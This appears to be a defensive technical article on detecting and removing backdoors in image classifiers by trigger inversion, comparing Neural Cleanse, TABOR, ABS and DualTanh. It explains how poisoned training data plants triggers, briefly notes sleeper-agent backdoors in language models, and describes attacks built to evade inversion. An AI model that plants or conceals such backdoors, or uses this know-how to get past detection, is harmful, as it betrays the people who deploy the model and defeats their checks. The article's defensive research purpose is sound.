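# Finding and removing neural network backdoors by trigger inversion under l0 and l2 norm constraints

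## What a backdoor is and why a search can find it

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its user expects. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger might be a sticker or a small patch of coloured pixels. The trigger usually makes the classifier predict a wrong label chosen by the attacker, called the target label.

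Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor in a trained network. The defender does not know the trigger, so they use optimisation to look for a small input change that makes the network give many clean inputs the same label. An unusually small change is evidence of a backdoor, and the defender can also use it to retrain the network to remove the backdoor. "Small" can mean that the change affects few pixels (the l0 norm) or that its overall magnitude is low (the l2 norm), and a search using one measure may miss a trigger that the other would find.

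Many organisations in 2026 build on weights that someone else trained, often without seeing the training data, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a dormant behaviour in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and model checkpoints that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers had not turned up in real-world attacks by January 2026, but they expect the incentive to use them to grow.

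### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first demonstrated this, and *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) illustrates it with a classifier of handwritten digits. The trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner, and the target label is 4. The attacker stamps the square on a random portion of the training images and changes their labels to 4, leaving the other images and labels unchanged. The attacker then trains the network as usual.

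Training adjusts the network to fit all of these examples at once. The network can do this easily by learning to classify the digit when the corner is dark and to output 4 when the corner contains a white square. These two rules hardly interfere with each other. In one of their digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to recognising the trigger.

Wang and colleagues planted a 4 × 4 pixel square in 28 × 28 pixel images. The network assigned 99.90% of the images carrying this trigger to the target label, a share called the attack success rate. Its accuracy on ordinary images, called clean accuracy, was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for the same kind of network trained on untouched data. Across their four tasks, they poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data.

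A user who receives this network will normally test it on held-back labelled images. None of them has a white square in the corner, so the second rule never applies and the network passes. The user also has no clean version of the network to compare it with, so they could not tell that accuracy had dropped by a third of a percentage point. Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, and in some versions it was slightly lower. A malware scan doesn't help either, because the backdoor is in the weights and involves no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes this distinction for language models.

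Testing more images won't reveal a backdoor unless the tester happens to try the right trigger. A 4 × 4 patch can sit in 625 positions on a 28 × 28 image, and it can take 65,536 patterns even if every pixel is pure black or white. That makes about 41 million candidates, before counting shades of grey or other shapes.

The attack also works outside the digit benchmark. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small yellow square, then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as someone adapting a downloaded model might do. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.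 A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored only 2.5 points lower on signs with the trigger than on clean ones. Retraining on clean data had therefore weakened the backdoor without removing it.

### What the defender has

The defender has the trained network and some clean, correctly labelled inputs, but not the poisoned training set. Without that set, as *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (2019) points out, the defender has no hint of what the trigger looks like. The defender also has no example of an input that carries the trigger.

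A defender who has the network's weights can calculate, for any input, how the score for label 4 would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This set of slopes is called the gradient. The defender can use it to start from an arbitrary change and improve it step by step, which takes far less computation than trying 41 million patches.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons labels cannot make a trigger as hard to work out as a cryptographic key. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and just as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on language models of 7 to 9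 billion parameters, a rule keyed to a single secret position became easier to reconstruct as it became easier to install. For a cryptographically hard rule, both the attack and the reconstruction did no better than chance.

The proof does not cover backdoors planted in other ways. Kaneko cites one example, a 2022 construction by Goldwasser and colleagues that hides the rule in the randomness of training. The proof also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone with only a downloaded network lacks. Trigger inversion has to work without these examples, so it relies instead on an expectation about the trigger's size.

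### Measuring the size of a change

A change to an input is a list of numbers, one for each entry, giving how far that entry moves. Suppose an input has four entries and the change is (3, 0, −4, 0). Three measures of its size, known as norms, come up throughout the work on trigger inversion:

- The l0 norm is the number of changed entries, here 2.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes, here 3 + 4 = 7.
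- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(9 + 16) = 5.

The l0 norm is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not alter the count, but the name is standard. For colour images, where each pixel is three numbers, it usually counts changed pixels. This count has no useful gradient because it moves in whole steps, so many searches use the l1 norm instead.

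The l0 and l2 norms can rank the same two changes differently. The change (2, 2, 2, 2) has an l0 norm of 4 and an l2 norm of √16 = 4, so it is larger than (3, 0, −4, 0) by l0 (4 versus 2) but smaller by l2 (4 versus 5). Because the l2 norm squares each entry, it penalizes a few large changes more heavily than many small ones.

With images, too, the norm a defender uses can determine which of two changes counts as smaller. Let pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Stamping a white 4 × 4 square on a black corner changes 16 pixels by 1 each, for an l0 norm of 16 and an l2 norm of 4. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.05 gives an l0 norm of 784 but an l2 norm of only 1.4.

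### One change for many inputs

An attacker can easily change an image classifier's prediction for a chosen picture by adding a faint pattern computed for that picture. This works even on networks that nobody has tampered with, so finding such a pattern is not a sign of a backdoor. The pattern does little on other pictures, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines a universal perturbation as a single change that is no larger than a set limit in a chosen norm and alters the prediction on at least a set share of images drawn from the natural distribution. The new labels can be anything under this definition, whereas trigger inversion also requires the inputs to all go to the same label.

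A backdoor trigger fits this description, except that somebody put it there on purpose. A stamped square overwrites the pixels beneath it, so the numerical change and its l2 norm vary from picture to picture, but the square always covers the same area.

### The size bound

The central inference of trigger inversion starts from a simple observation by Wang and colleagues. Suppose the network has a trigger of size T that sends every input to label t. Now consider all the changes that send every input to t, and call the size of the smallest one d(t). The trigger is itself one of these changes, so the smallest cannot be larger than the trigger:

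d(t) ≤ T

This holds whatever the trigger looks like and however the attacker planted it. Real triggers occasionally fail, so in practice the defender searches for a change that works on nearly all inputs. The same reasoning applies as long as the trigger also works on nearly all inputs.

The defender cannot detect a backdoor from the bound alone, because they do not know T, but they can compare labels. If a network has no backdoor for 3, a single fixed change that turns every digit into a 3 has to overcome the evidence for a 1 in some pictures and for an 8 in others, so it should have to be large. The backdoor for 4 lets the trigger produce that label without overcoming such evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore expect d(t) to be far smaller than the corresponding value for every other label. The defender estimates the smallest change for each label and looks for one that is abnormally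 small.

Their digit classifier illustrates the bound. The planted square had a size of 16, and the search found a working trigger of size 12.00, counting each partly overwritten pixel as a fraction. On a face classifier, the planted trigger had a size of 576 and the recovered one 171.11. The recovered trigger can be smaller because the network may not have learned every pixel of the original. The defender therefore gets a trigger that works, but it may not be the one the attacker used.

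Using the bound to decide whether a model has a backdoor relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the trigger is small in the norm that the search uses, it works on many inputs, and clean labels need larger changes.

If the trigger is large in the chosen norm, the bound still holds but is no longer useful, because d(t) may be no smaller than the values for clean labels. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) gives the examples of a tennis ball added to a picture of a dog and glasses added to a face, and acknowledges that such triggers violate its basic assumption about the attacker. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) does not commit to any one distance, because a change can be small under one and large under another. It adds that there may be no obvious distance under which the change is small for triggers that warp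 the image.

An attacker can also train the trigger to work on a single source class, so that it makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. The bound then covers only inputs from that class, and a search for one change that works on all inputs may find nothing unusual. Searching each pair of source class and target label separately solves this, but it raises the number of searches for ten digits from 10 to 90. A face classifier with 1,283 labels, a size that Wang and colleagues tested, would require more than 1.6 million searches.

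The assumption about clean labels is empirical, and there was reason to doubt it before trigger inversion existed. On six unattacked networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations with an l2 norm of about 4% of that of an average image that changed the prediction on 82% to 90% of images not used to compute them. In the network whose new labels they mapped, the altered predictions went mostly to a few dominant labels. This suggests that some clean labels are much easier to reach than others, though it is not quite a counterexample because they had not required a single target label. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* also allows that some clean pairs of classes may need a change as small as a true backdoor pair does. Researchers call such small changes on unattacked networks natural triggers, which can cause false alarms.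 The comparison also needs most labels to be clean, because otherwise there is no normal size to compare with. Wang and colleagues assume this, reasoning that an attacker who planted many backdoors would risk discovery.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the bound only establishes that a small working change exists. The defender still has to find it, and following the gradient does not always lead there. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) points to two attacks that exploit this difficulty. GRASP narrows the range of near-copies of the trigger that still work, which makes gradient-based search harder while barely weakening the backdoor. BELT trains the network to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so a search that comes close gets little signal that it is close.

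## Neural Cleanse's search for a mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) applies the size bound by searching for the smallest stamp that works for each label. Most later methods build on this search. It can miss triggers that spread across the whole image, and newer methods have replaced it for those. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lists FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and BAN, which search the network's internal features instead of its input pixels, and UNICORN, which searches both.

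### A trigger as two arrays

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original the trigger covers. The pattern gives the colour to put there. Stamping the trigger on an image x produces a new image x′:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The formula applies to each pixel separately. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between mix the two. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 0.2, a white pattern (1) and a mask value of 0.75 give a new brightness of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. In colour images, the red, green and blue values of a pixel share one mask value, so the pixel counts once. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the search sets 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values. It uses the same values for every image, which makes the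 result a universal perturbation.

The attacks that Wang and colleagues wanted to detect use only mask values of 0 and 1, which leave a pixel untouched or cover it fully. A search restricted to those two values could not use gradients. A continuous mask makes gradients available because the pattern's opacity can change slightly at any pixel.

The search must also keep the mask values between 0 and 1. The method's code (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*) does this with the function tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number for each pixel, and the code takes the tanh of that number, halves the result and adds a half. It treats the pattern's colours in the same way.

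### The objective

For a candidate label t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·‖m‖₁

over the defender's clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction for the stamped image. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to t. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so lowering it makes the trigger more effective. The second term is the l1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values, multiplied by a weight λ. Lowering this term makes the trigger smaller. The search uses Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the size of its steps.

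Wang and colleagues wanted a trigger that covers few pixels, so they used the mask's l1 norm in place of its l0 norm. The two norms are equal for a mask of only zeros and ones, so a 4 × 4 square of ones has a norm of 16 under both. For a mask with fractional values, the l1 norm is never larger than the l0 norm, because no pixel can add more than 1 to it.

There is also a mathematical reason to choose the l1 norm. *Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l 0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls* (2021) proves that, when every entry is between -1 and 1, the l1 norm is the closest convex function that never exceeds the l0 norm. Gradient descent on a convex function cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point, but the whole objective is still not convex because it includes the network.

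The l1 norm also penalizes all mask values at the same rate. Lowering a value by 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.01λ, whether the value was 0.9 or 0.02. If the penalty used squared values, this reduction would shrink as the value approached zero, so the penalty would do little to push small values all the way to zero.

A mask can have a low l1 norm and still change many pixels. A mask value of 0.02 on all 784 pixels of a digit image gives an l1 norm of 15.7, less than the solid square's 16, although it changes 49 times as many pixels. Finding a trigger that changes only a few pixels is therefore a separate problem from minimizing the l1 norm.

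### Adjusting λ

If λ is too large, the cheapest solution is an empty mask that flips nothing. If it is too small, the mask can spread across the image, because covering more pixels costs almost nothing. No single value suits every network and label, so the code changes λ as the search runs:

1. λ starts at zero, so the search first looks for any stamp that works, whatever its size.
2. After ten rounds in a row with at least 99% of the stamped images going to the candidate label, the code switches the penalty on at a preset value.
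3. From then on, ten rounds in a row at or above 99% multiply λ by 1.5, which shrinks the mask. Ten rounds in a row below 99% divide λ by about 1.84, which lets the mask grow back.
4. The code saves the smallest mask that has reached 99% so far. It stops early if 20 rounds in a row bring no real improvement, provided that λ has moved both up and down.

Wang and colleagues found that their detection results were not sensitive to the exact threshold. But according to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion in general needs careful tuning to produce meaningful patterns.

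Because every label's trigger has to reach the same success rate, the defender can compare trigger sizes fairly, but the success rate itself is almost no help in identifying which label has a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on one clean and four backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neural Cleanse found triggers with success rates above 99% in all five, and the rates for backdoored and ordinary classes differed by less than one percentage point. Mask size separated the classes better, although there was a sizeable gap in the clean version too.

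### One search per label

The objective contains a particular label t, but the defender does not know which label the attacker chose. Neural Cleanse therefore runs the search from scratch for each label, which takes a lot of computation for a face classifier with 2,622 people. Even a defender with a good guess at the target label would need the other searches for comparison.

Each search will usually return a mask and pattern. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *TABOR* that the objective has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves, so the search can settle on one even for a label without a backdoor.

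Trigger inversion can find an effective trigger even in a model with no planted backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied Neural Cleanse's stamping formula to an image classifier that nobody had attacked. They found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to one label. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%.

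### The six test networks

Wang and colleagues tested their method on six backdoored networks and a clean counterpart of each. They made four of the backdoored networks themselves with the BadNets attack, using a white corner square that covered roughly 1% of the image.

The other two were face recognition networks already infected by the developers of a different method, Trojan Attack, which does not need the original training data. The attacker picks some neurons inside a trained network, designs a trigger that excites them strongly, and retrains the network to connect those neurons to the target label. These triggers were larger and had more complicated patterns.

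| Network | Labels | Image size | Planted trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 28 × 28 | 4 × 4 square | 99.90% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 square | 97.40% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 55 × 47 | 5 × 5 square | 97.20% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 224 × 224 | 24 × 24 square | 97.03% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | Square, 7% of the image | 99.9% |
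| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | Text and a symbol, 7% of the image | 97.6% |

The networks ranged from four layers for the digits to 16 for the larger face images. PubFig had only 5,850 training images, so Wang and colleagues started from an existing face network and retrained its last four layers.

All six recovered triggers had success rates above 97.5%, while the planted triggers all exceeded 97.0%. This slight improvement is unsurprising because the search optimises directly for success. In every backdoored network, the mask for the target label was much smaller than the mask for any other label. Wang and colleagues could still distinguish infected networks from clean ones when they searched with half of the test images instead of the training images, which is closer to what a defender would have.

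### Do both triggers use the same neurons?

A recovered trigger could produce the target label without using the planted backdoor. In the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one, but in the two Trojan Attack networks it appeared elsewhere and looked different. Wang and colleagues therefore compared what the recovered and planted triggers do inside the network.

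The researchers looked at the second-to-last layer, whose neurons represent the features the network uses to choose a label. They ranked the neurons by how much their activation, or output, differed between clean images and images with the trigger. When they set all but the top 1% of the layer's neurons to zero, the attack still worked. They then measured the average activation of the top 1% on 1,000 images.

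In the digit network, the average was 1.19 for clean images, 4.20 with the recovered trigger and 4.74 with the planted one. In the traffic-sign network, the three figures were 42.86, 270.11 and 304.05. The recovered trigger also raised the average in the Trojan Attack networks, but only to about half the level the planted trigger produced. In Trojan Square, for example, it rose from 2.14 to 8.10, compared with 17.11 for the planted trigger.

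This test shows that the recovered trigger excites the backdoor's neurons, but it may excite others too. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger. They divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists would score 1. The four BadNets networks scored between 0.58 and 0.89. The two Trojan Attack networks scored 0.10 and 0.12.

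For BadNets, this is good evidence that the search found the planted backdoor. In the Trojan Attack networks, the recovered trigger led to the right label but relied mostly on different neurons from the original trigger. Wang and colleagues think that Trojan Attack disturbs many neurons besides the ones it targets, so many different triggers work, and that their search finds the smallest. A defender who used that trigger to decide which neurons to remove could miss much of the backdoor.

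### TABOR: penalties for large and scattered masks

Guo and colleagues kept the mask and pattern but changed what the search penalises. They ran the basic search on a clean traffic-sign network and a backdoored one, then examined the false triggers it returned. Many were far too large, and others consisted of pixels scattered over the image. Their method, TABOR, adds a penalty for each fault.

The size penalty is the sum of the l1 and l2 norms of the mask, a combination known as the elastic net. TABOR applies the same penalty to the part of the pattern that lies outside the mask, where colours don't affect the stamped image.

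The penalty for scatter compares each mask value with its neighbours to the right and below:

s(m) = Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)²

Suppose a mask fully covers 16 pixels away from the edges of the image. If they form a 4 × 4 block, only the pairs of neighbouring pixels across its border differ, and s(m) is 16. If no two of them touch, each differs from all four of its neighbours, and s(m) is 64. The l1 norm is 16 in both cases, so Neural Cleanse's size penalty is the same for both, while TABOR, which also penalises s(m), favours the block. TABOR applies the same smoothness penalty to the pattern outside the mask.

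Two further penalties deal with other kinds of false trigger. One is high if the network cannot recognise an image after the masked area is blanked out, which suggests that the trigger was hiding the object itself. The other is high if the trigger alone does not produce the target label, which discourages irrelevant pixels around the real trigger. TABOR replaces the single λ with six weights. It starts them small and raises or lowers them according to the success rate.

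Guo and colleagues base these penalties on the assumption that the trigger is a geometric shape or a common symbol in a corner of the image, and they exclude irregular triggers such as watermarks. If an attacker scattered the trigger's pixels or put them over the main object, the penalties would push the search away from the trigger.

The published version of TABOR, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by Guo, Wang and colleagues, keeps the size penalty but drops the one for scatter. It also adds a pruning step, which runs a second optimisation to find the part of the recovered trigger that matters most to the prediction.

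The TABOR paper compares its method with Neural Cleanse on 100 backdoored networks, 20 for each of five datasets. It scores the overlap between the recovered mask and the planted one from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The average score was 0.58 for Neural Cleanse and 0.68 for TABOR on handwritten digits, and 0.11 and 0.42 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. TABOR identified the true target label in all 100 networks, sometimes along with other labels, while Neural Cleanse did so in 54.

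Much of this improvement came from TABOR's new test for deciding which label's trigger is abnormal, rather than from the search. When Guo and colleagues applied that test to the triggers Neural Cleanse had recovered, the number of correct identifications rose from 54 to 82.

### ABS: finding suspicious neurons first

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) began with a different weakness, that the pattern Neural Cleanse recovers can depend on its random starting point. They planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger in a network that classifies small photographs, with "airplane" as the target label. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of cases and a pattern that looked like a wing in the other 40%. A wing makes any picture look more like an airplane, so it satisfies the objective, but it may be no smaller than the triggers for clean labels.

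ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) examines the network's neurons before it searches for a trigger. Several of the same researchers had designed Trojan Attack, which works by taking over particular neurons. ABS assumes that most backdoors produce at least one compromised neuron, even when the attacker only poisoned the training data.

ABS feeds the network a clean image and records the activations in one layer. It then varies the activation of a single neuron, holding the rest of the layer fixed, and observes how each label's score changes. In Liu and colleagues' illustrative example, a neuron normally has an activation of 20, and the target label's score rises sharply when the activation is near 70.

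ABS repeats this on images from different classes. For each neuron and label, it records the smallest rise across the images, because a backdoor should work on all of them while an ordinary feature may matter only for some. It then scores each neuron by subtracting the second-largest of these rises from the largest. The score is high if the neuron raises one label alone and low if it raises several together, as neurons that detect common features tend to do.

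In the main tests, ABS took the ten most suspicious neurons and searched for a trigger for each. This search also uses a mask and a pattern, but mainly optimises them to excite the chosen neuron while changing the others in its layer as little as possible. It penalises large masks, with a heavy extra penalty above a set limit. Ordinary neurons are hard to excite alone because they often respond to the same parts of an image, but Liu and colleagues expect a backdoor's neuron to be more independent. If the trigger also changes the classification of clean images that the search did not use, they treat the network as backdoored. Neural Cleanse relies instead on how small the trigger is.

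Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, with one clean image per label. For most combinations of network and trigger, the recovered triggers worked on 90% to 100% of images. Triggers recovered from clean networks usually had much lower success rates, but the rate reached 80% for a few networks. In some of these, the recovered "trigger" looked like antlers and made the network classify other images as deer.

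Liu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on their backdoored networks that classify small photographs, with triggers covering about 6% of the image. It found the target label in 60% to 73% of cases when it had all 50,000 training images, and in 7% to 27% when it had one image per label. They compared these figures with scores of 98% to 100% for ABS, but the ABS scores are average success rates of its recovered triggers, not detection rates.

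ABS depends on a single neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks to spread the backdoor's effect over many neurons. ABS still detected all of these networks, but it had to search for triggers for the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack could require several neurons to act together. ABS could stimulate groups of neurons, but the number of combinations to try would grow quickly.

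## Searching for the fewest changed pixels

A defender who expects a small patch would ideally look for the trigger that changes the fewest pixels. Gradient descent can't minimise this number directly, because the l0 norm counts a changed pixel as one however small the change is. If a pixel's change shrinks from 0.30 to 0.01, the count stays the same. It drops by one only when the change reaches exactly zero. The slope is undefined at that point and zero everywhere else, so gradient descent can't use it to find which pixels the trigger could leave unchanged.

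Trying every combination of pixels would take far too long, because a 32 × 32 image contains more than 10⁷⁰ sets of 39 pixels, even before colours are chosen. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that finding the smallest l0 change is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Practical searches use an approximation, most commonly the l1 penalty that Neural Cleanse puts on its mask.

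### Faint pixels left by an l1 mask

The l1 penalty depends only on the sum of the mask values, so the search will make many faint changes instead of one strong change if the faint ones raise the target label's score more.

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters. The team used Neural Cleanse to look for a natural trigger that would make a clean image classifier label planes as dogs. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. In ten runs, a large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1, which leaves a pixel with at least 90% of its original value. The trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the test images. The team's own method, which has no mask, found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

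When Tao and colleagues deleted the faint pixels afterwards, starting with the smallest mask values, the success rate began to fall quickly at around 150 pixels. Many of the 725 changes were therefore unnecessary, but the trigger still needed several times as many pixels as the one found without a mask.

They repeated the comparison for all 90 pairs of a source class and a target label. At full size, Neural Cleanse's triggers succeeded 65.52% of the time on average. When cut down to the size of the maskless triggers, they averaged 39.83%, and the one for turning planes into horses worked only 7.3% of the time. The maskless triggers averaged 78.22%.

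Tao and colleagues attribute the problem to the multiplication in Neural Cleanse's stamping formula. The change to a pixel is m·(Δ − x), the mask value times the difference between the pattern's colour and the original. If the mask value is 0.02, moving the pattern's colour by 0.5 changes the stamped pixel by only 0.01, so the search gets little guidance about which colour would work. If the colour is wrong, raising the mask value makes the trigger worse. A pixel that would be useful with a high mask value and the right colour can therefore stay faint. In their plots of the loss around a solution, Neural Cleanse's surface had several dips where a search could get stuck, while the surface for their own method sloped down a single valley.

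### Deleting the least important pixels

Another way round the problem is to search with a norm that has a useful gradient and remove pixels between searches. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed such a procedure for attacking one image at a time:

1. Find a change with a small l2 norm that produces the target label, using only the pixels that may still change. At the start, this means all of them.
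2. Multiply each pixel's change by the slope of the attack objective at that pixel. The product estimates how much the change contributes to the new label.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, and never let it change again.
4. Search again, starting from the previous solution, and stop when the remaining pixels can no longer produce the target label.

The second step matters because the pixel that changed most may not contribute the most. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.4 where the slope is 0.1, and another by 0.1 where the slope is 0.9. Multiplying change by slope gives contributions of 0.04 and 0.09, so the procedure drops the first pixel even though its change is four times as large. When Carlini and Wagner instead dropped the pixel with the smallest change, they ended up with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

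For single images, the procedure needed 16 changed pixels in the average case to make a network classify a handwritten digit as a chosen other digit, and 13 to make it assign a CIFAR-10 photograph to a chosen wrong class. It succeeded every time. An earlier attack that started with no changed pixels and added them gradually needed at least 45 for the digits and 58 for the photographs.

Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". The procedure stops when it cannot make the next deletion, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose that early on, when hundreds of other pixels still contribute, pixels A and B have nearly the same effect. The procedure deletes A because its contribution is slightly lower. Once most of the other pixels are deleted, the best small trigger might combine A with those that remain. The search can't find that trigger because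 it never allows a deleted pixel to change again.

Tao and colleagues adapted this attack to trigger inversion by optimising one change over a whole set of images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting triggers were on average 17% larger than those from their own method, with success rates 28% lower. For a few class pairs, such as birds to planes, the two methods' triggers were the same size. For planes to birds, the trigger was 131% larger and worked on 50% of images, compared with 79% for their own method.

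The adapted procedure is also slow because it has to calculate and sort the contributions of all the pixels across all the images. It took about 11 times as long as the maskless method on CIFAR-10, and the gap was much wider on larger images.

### Two curves for each pixel

The maskless method optimises the change itself. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues call it DualTanh, after the two tanh curves it uses for each colour value of each pixel, one to control how much the value increases and the other how much it decreases.

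Let u(z) = ½(tanh z + 1), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from very negative to very positive. The search adjusts two unrestricted numbers, p for the increase and n for the decrease. With brightness running from 0 to 255, the stamped image is

x′ = clip(x + 255·u(p) − 255·u(n))

where "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 255. The search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + α·[Σ max u(p/10) + Σ max u(n/10)]

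over the clean images. The first term is the same cross-entropy loss that Neural Cleanse uses. Each sum runs over the pixels, and "max" takes the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values, so that changing all three costs no more than changing one. The weight α rises or falls with the success rate during the search.

The bracketed part approximates the number of changed pixels. A pixel adds almost nothing to it if both of its numbers are far below zero, and almost 1 if one of them is far above. Raising both would add nearly 2 while their effects on the image cancel out, so doing so doesn't help the search.

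The method depends on the curve being nearly flat where pixels are left unchanged. At p = −3, the increase is about 0.6 of a brightness level, and at p = −5 it is about 0.01. Lower values change the pixel even less. The optimiser can therefore overshoot or wobble in this region with almost no effect on the pixel, whereas it would be hard to hold a change at exactly zero. The curve still slopes slightly here, with about a hundredth of its steepest slope at p = −3, so the optimiser can bring a pixel back if the trigger needs it, which the Carlini–Wagner procedure cannot do.

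Dividing p by 10 stretches the penalty curve. At p = −3, lowering p further barely changes the image but still reduces the penalty, which is about 0.35 there, so the penalty keeps pushing the pixel towards no change.

If a single tanh curve covered both directions, the search would tend to settle on maximum changes, because the curve is flat at the two extremes and steepest at "no change". The change would be 255·tanh(b), which ranges from a full decrease to a full increase. "No change" would sit at b = 0, and moving b to just 0.1 would shift the pixel by 25 brightness levels.

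Tao and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the method and searching ten times for a trigger that makes the model classify planes as dogs. The full version changed 38.7 pixels on average. With one variable for both increases and decreases in brightness, the search changed all 1,024 pixels. With one variable that could only increase brightness, it changed 84.5 pixels, and the average success rate fell from 80% to 73%. Removing the tanh from the penalty raised the average only to 46.4 pixels. Most of the benefit on this pair came from using separate variables for increases and decreases.

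DualTanh adds to the original pixel, while Neural Cleanse can replace it. The two are equivalent for the most saturated colours. For example, adding the maximum to red and green and subtracting the maximum from blue turns any pixel pure yellow. But no fixed addition can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, because the change required depends on the pixel's original colour.

### The clipped version

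The tanh in the stamping formula slows the search down. Even when a pixel's change is close to zero, the optimiser continues to make tiny adjustments to it through the whole network. Tao and colleagues therefore tried replacing the curve with a straight line cut off at both ends:

x′ = clip(x + clip(255·p) − clip(255·n))

Any p of zero or less now gives no increase, and any p of one or more gives a full increase. The penalty still uses tanh curves. On clean networks, this version was faster and found natural triggers that were just as good.

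The straight line with a cut-off was not sufficient for scanning networks with planted backdoors, and the researchers found that these needed the original tanh formula. They suspect that a network trained on poisoned data has more complicated boundaries between its labels, so the search needs a smoother loss to avoid getting stuck. The cut-off does make it easier to get stuck, because the line is completely flat below zero and the classification loss has no gradient there to change the pixel, whereas tanh always leaves a small one.

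### Natural triggers on ImageNet

Tao and colleagues then compared the methods on a clean network trained on ImageNet, whose images have 50,176 pixels (224 × 224). They chose eight pairs of classes at random. The source class was loggerhead turtle or Persian cat, and the target label was snowbird, robin, grouse or kangaroo. Each search used 50 images, the most that the adapted Carlini–Wagner procedure could fit in memory. They also adapted a search for universal perturbations, which lets every pixel change but limits how far any one value can move (here, 8 levels out of 255).

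| Search | Minutes per trigger | Changed pixels | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted | 846–1,080 | 1,063–2,165 | 0.75% |
| Universal perturbation, adapted | 21–23 | 50,171–50,176 | 5.75% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.0–9.5 | 25,688–29,165 | 42.25% |
| DualTanh | 4.0–4.5 | 432–822 | 62.25% |

The success rates are for images not used in the searches. Neural Cleanse changed about 26,000 pixels for most pairs, roughly half the image. DualTanh's triggers were 32 to 61 times smaller and had a higher success rate for every pair.

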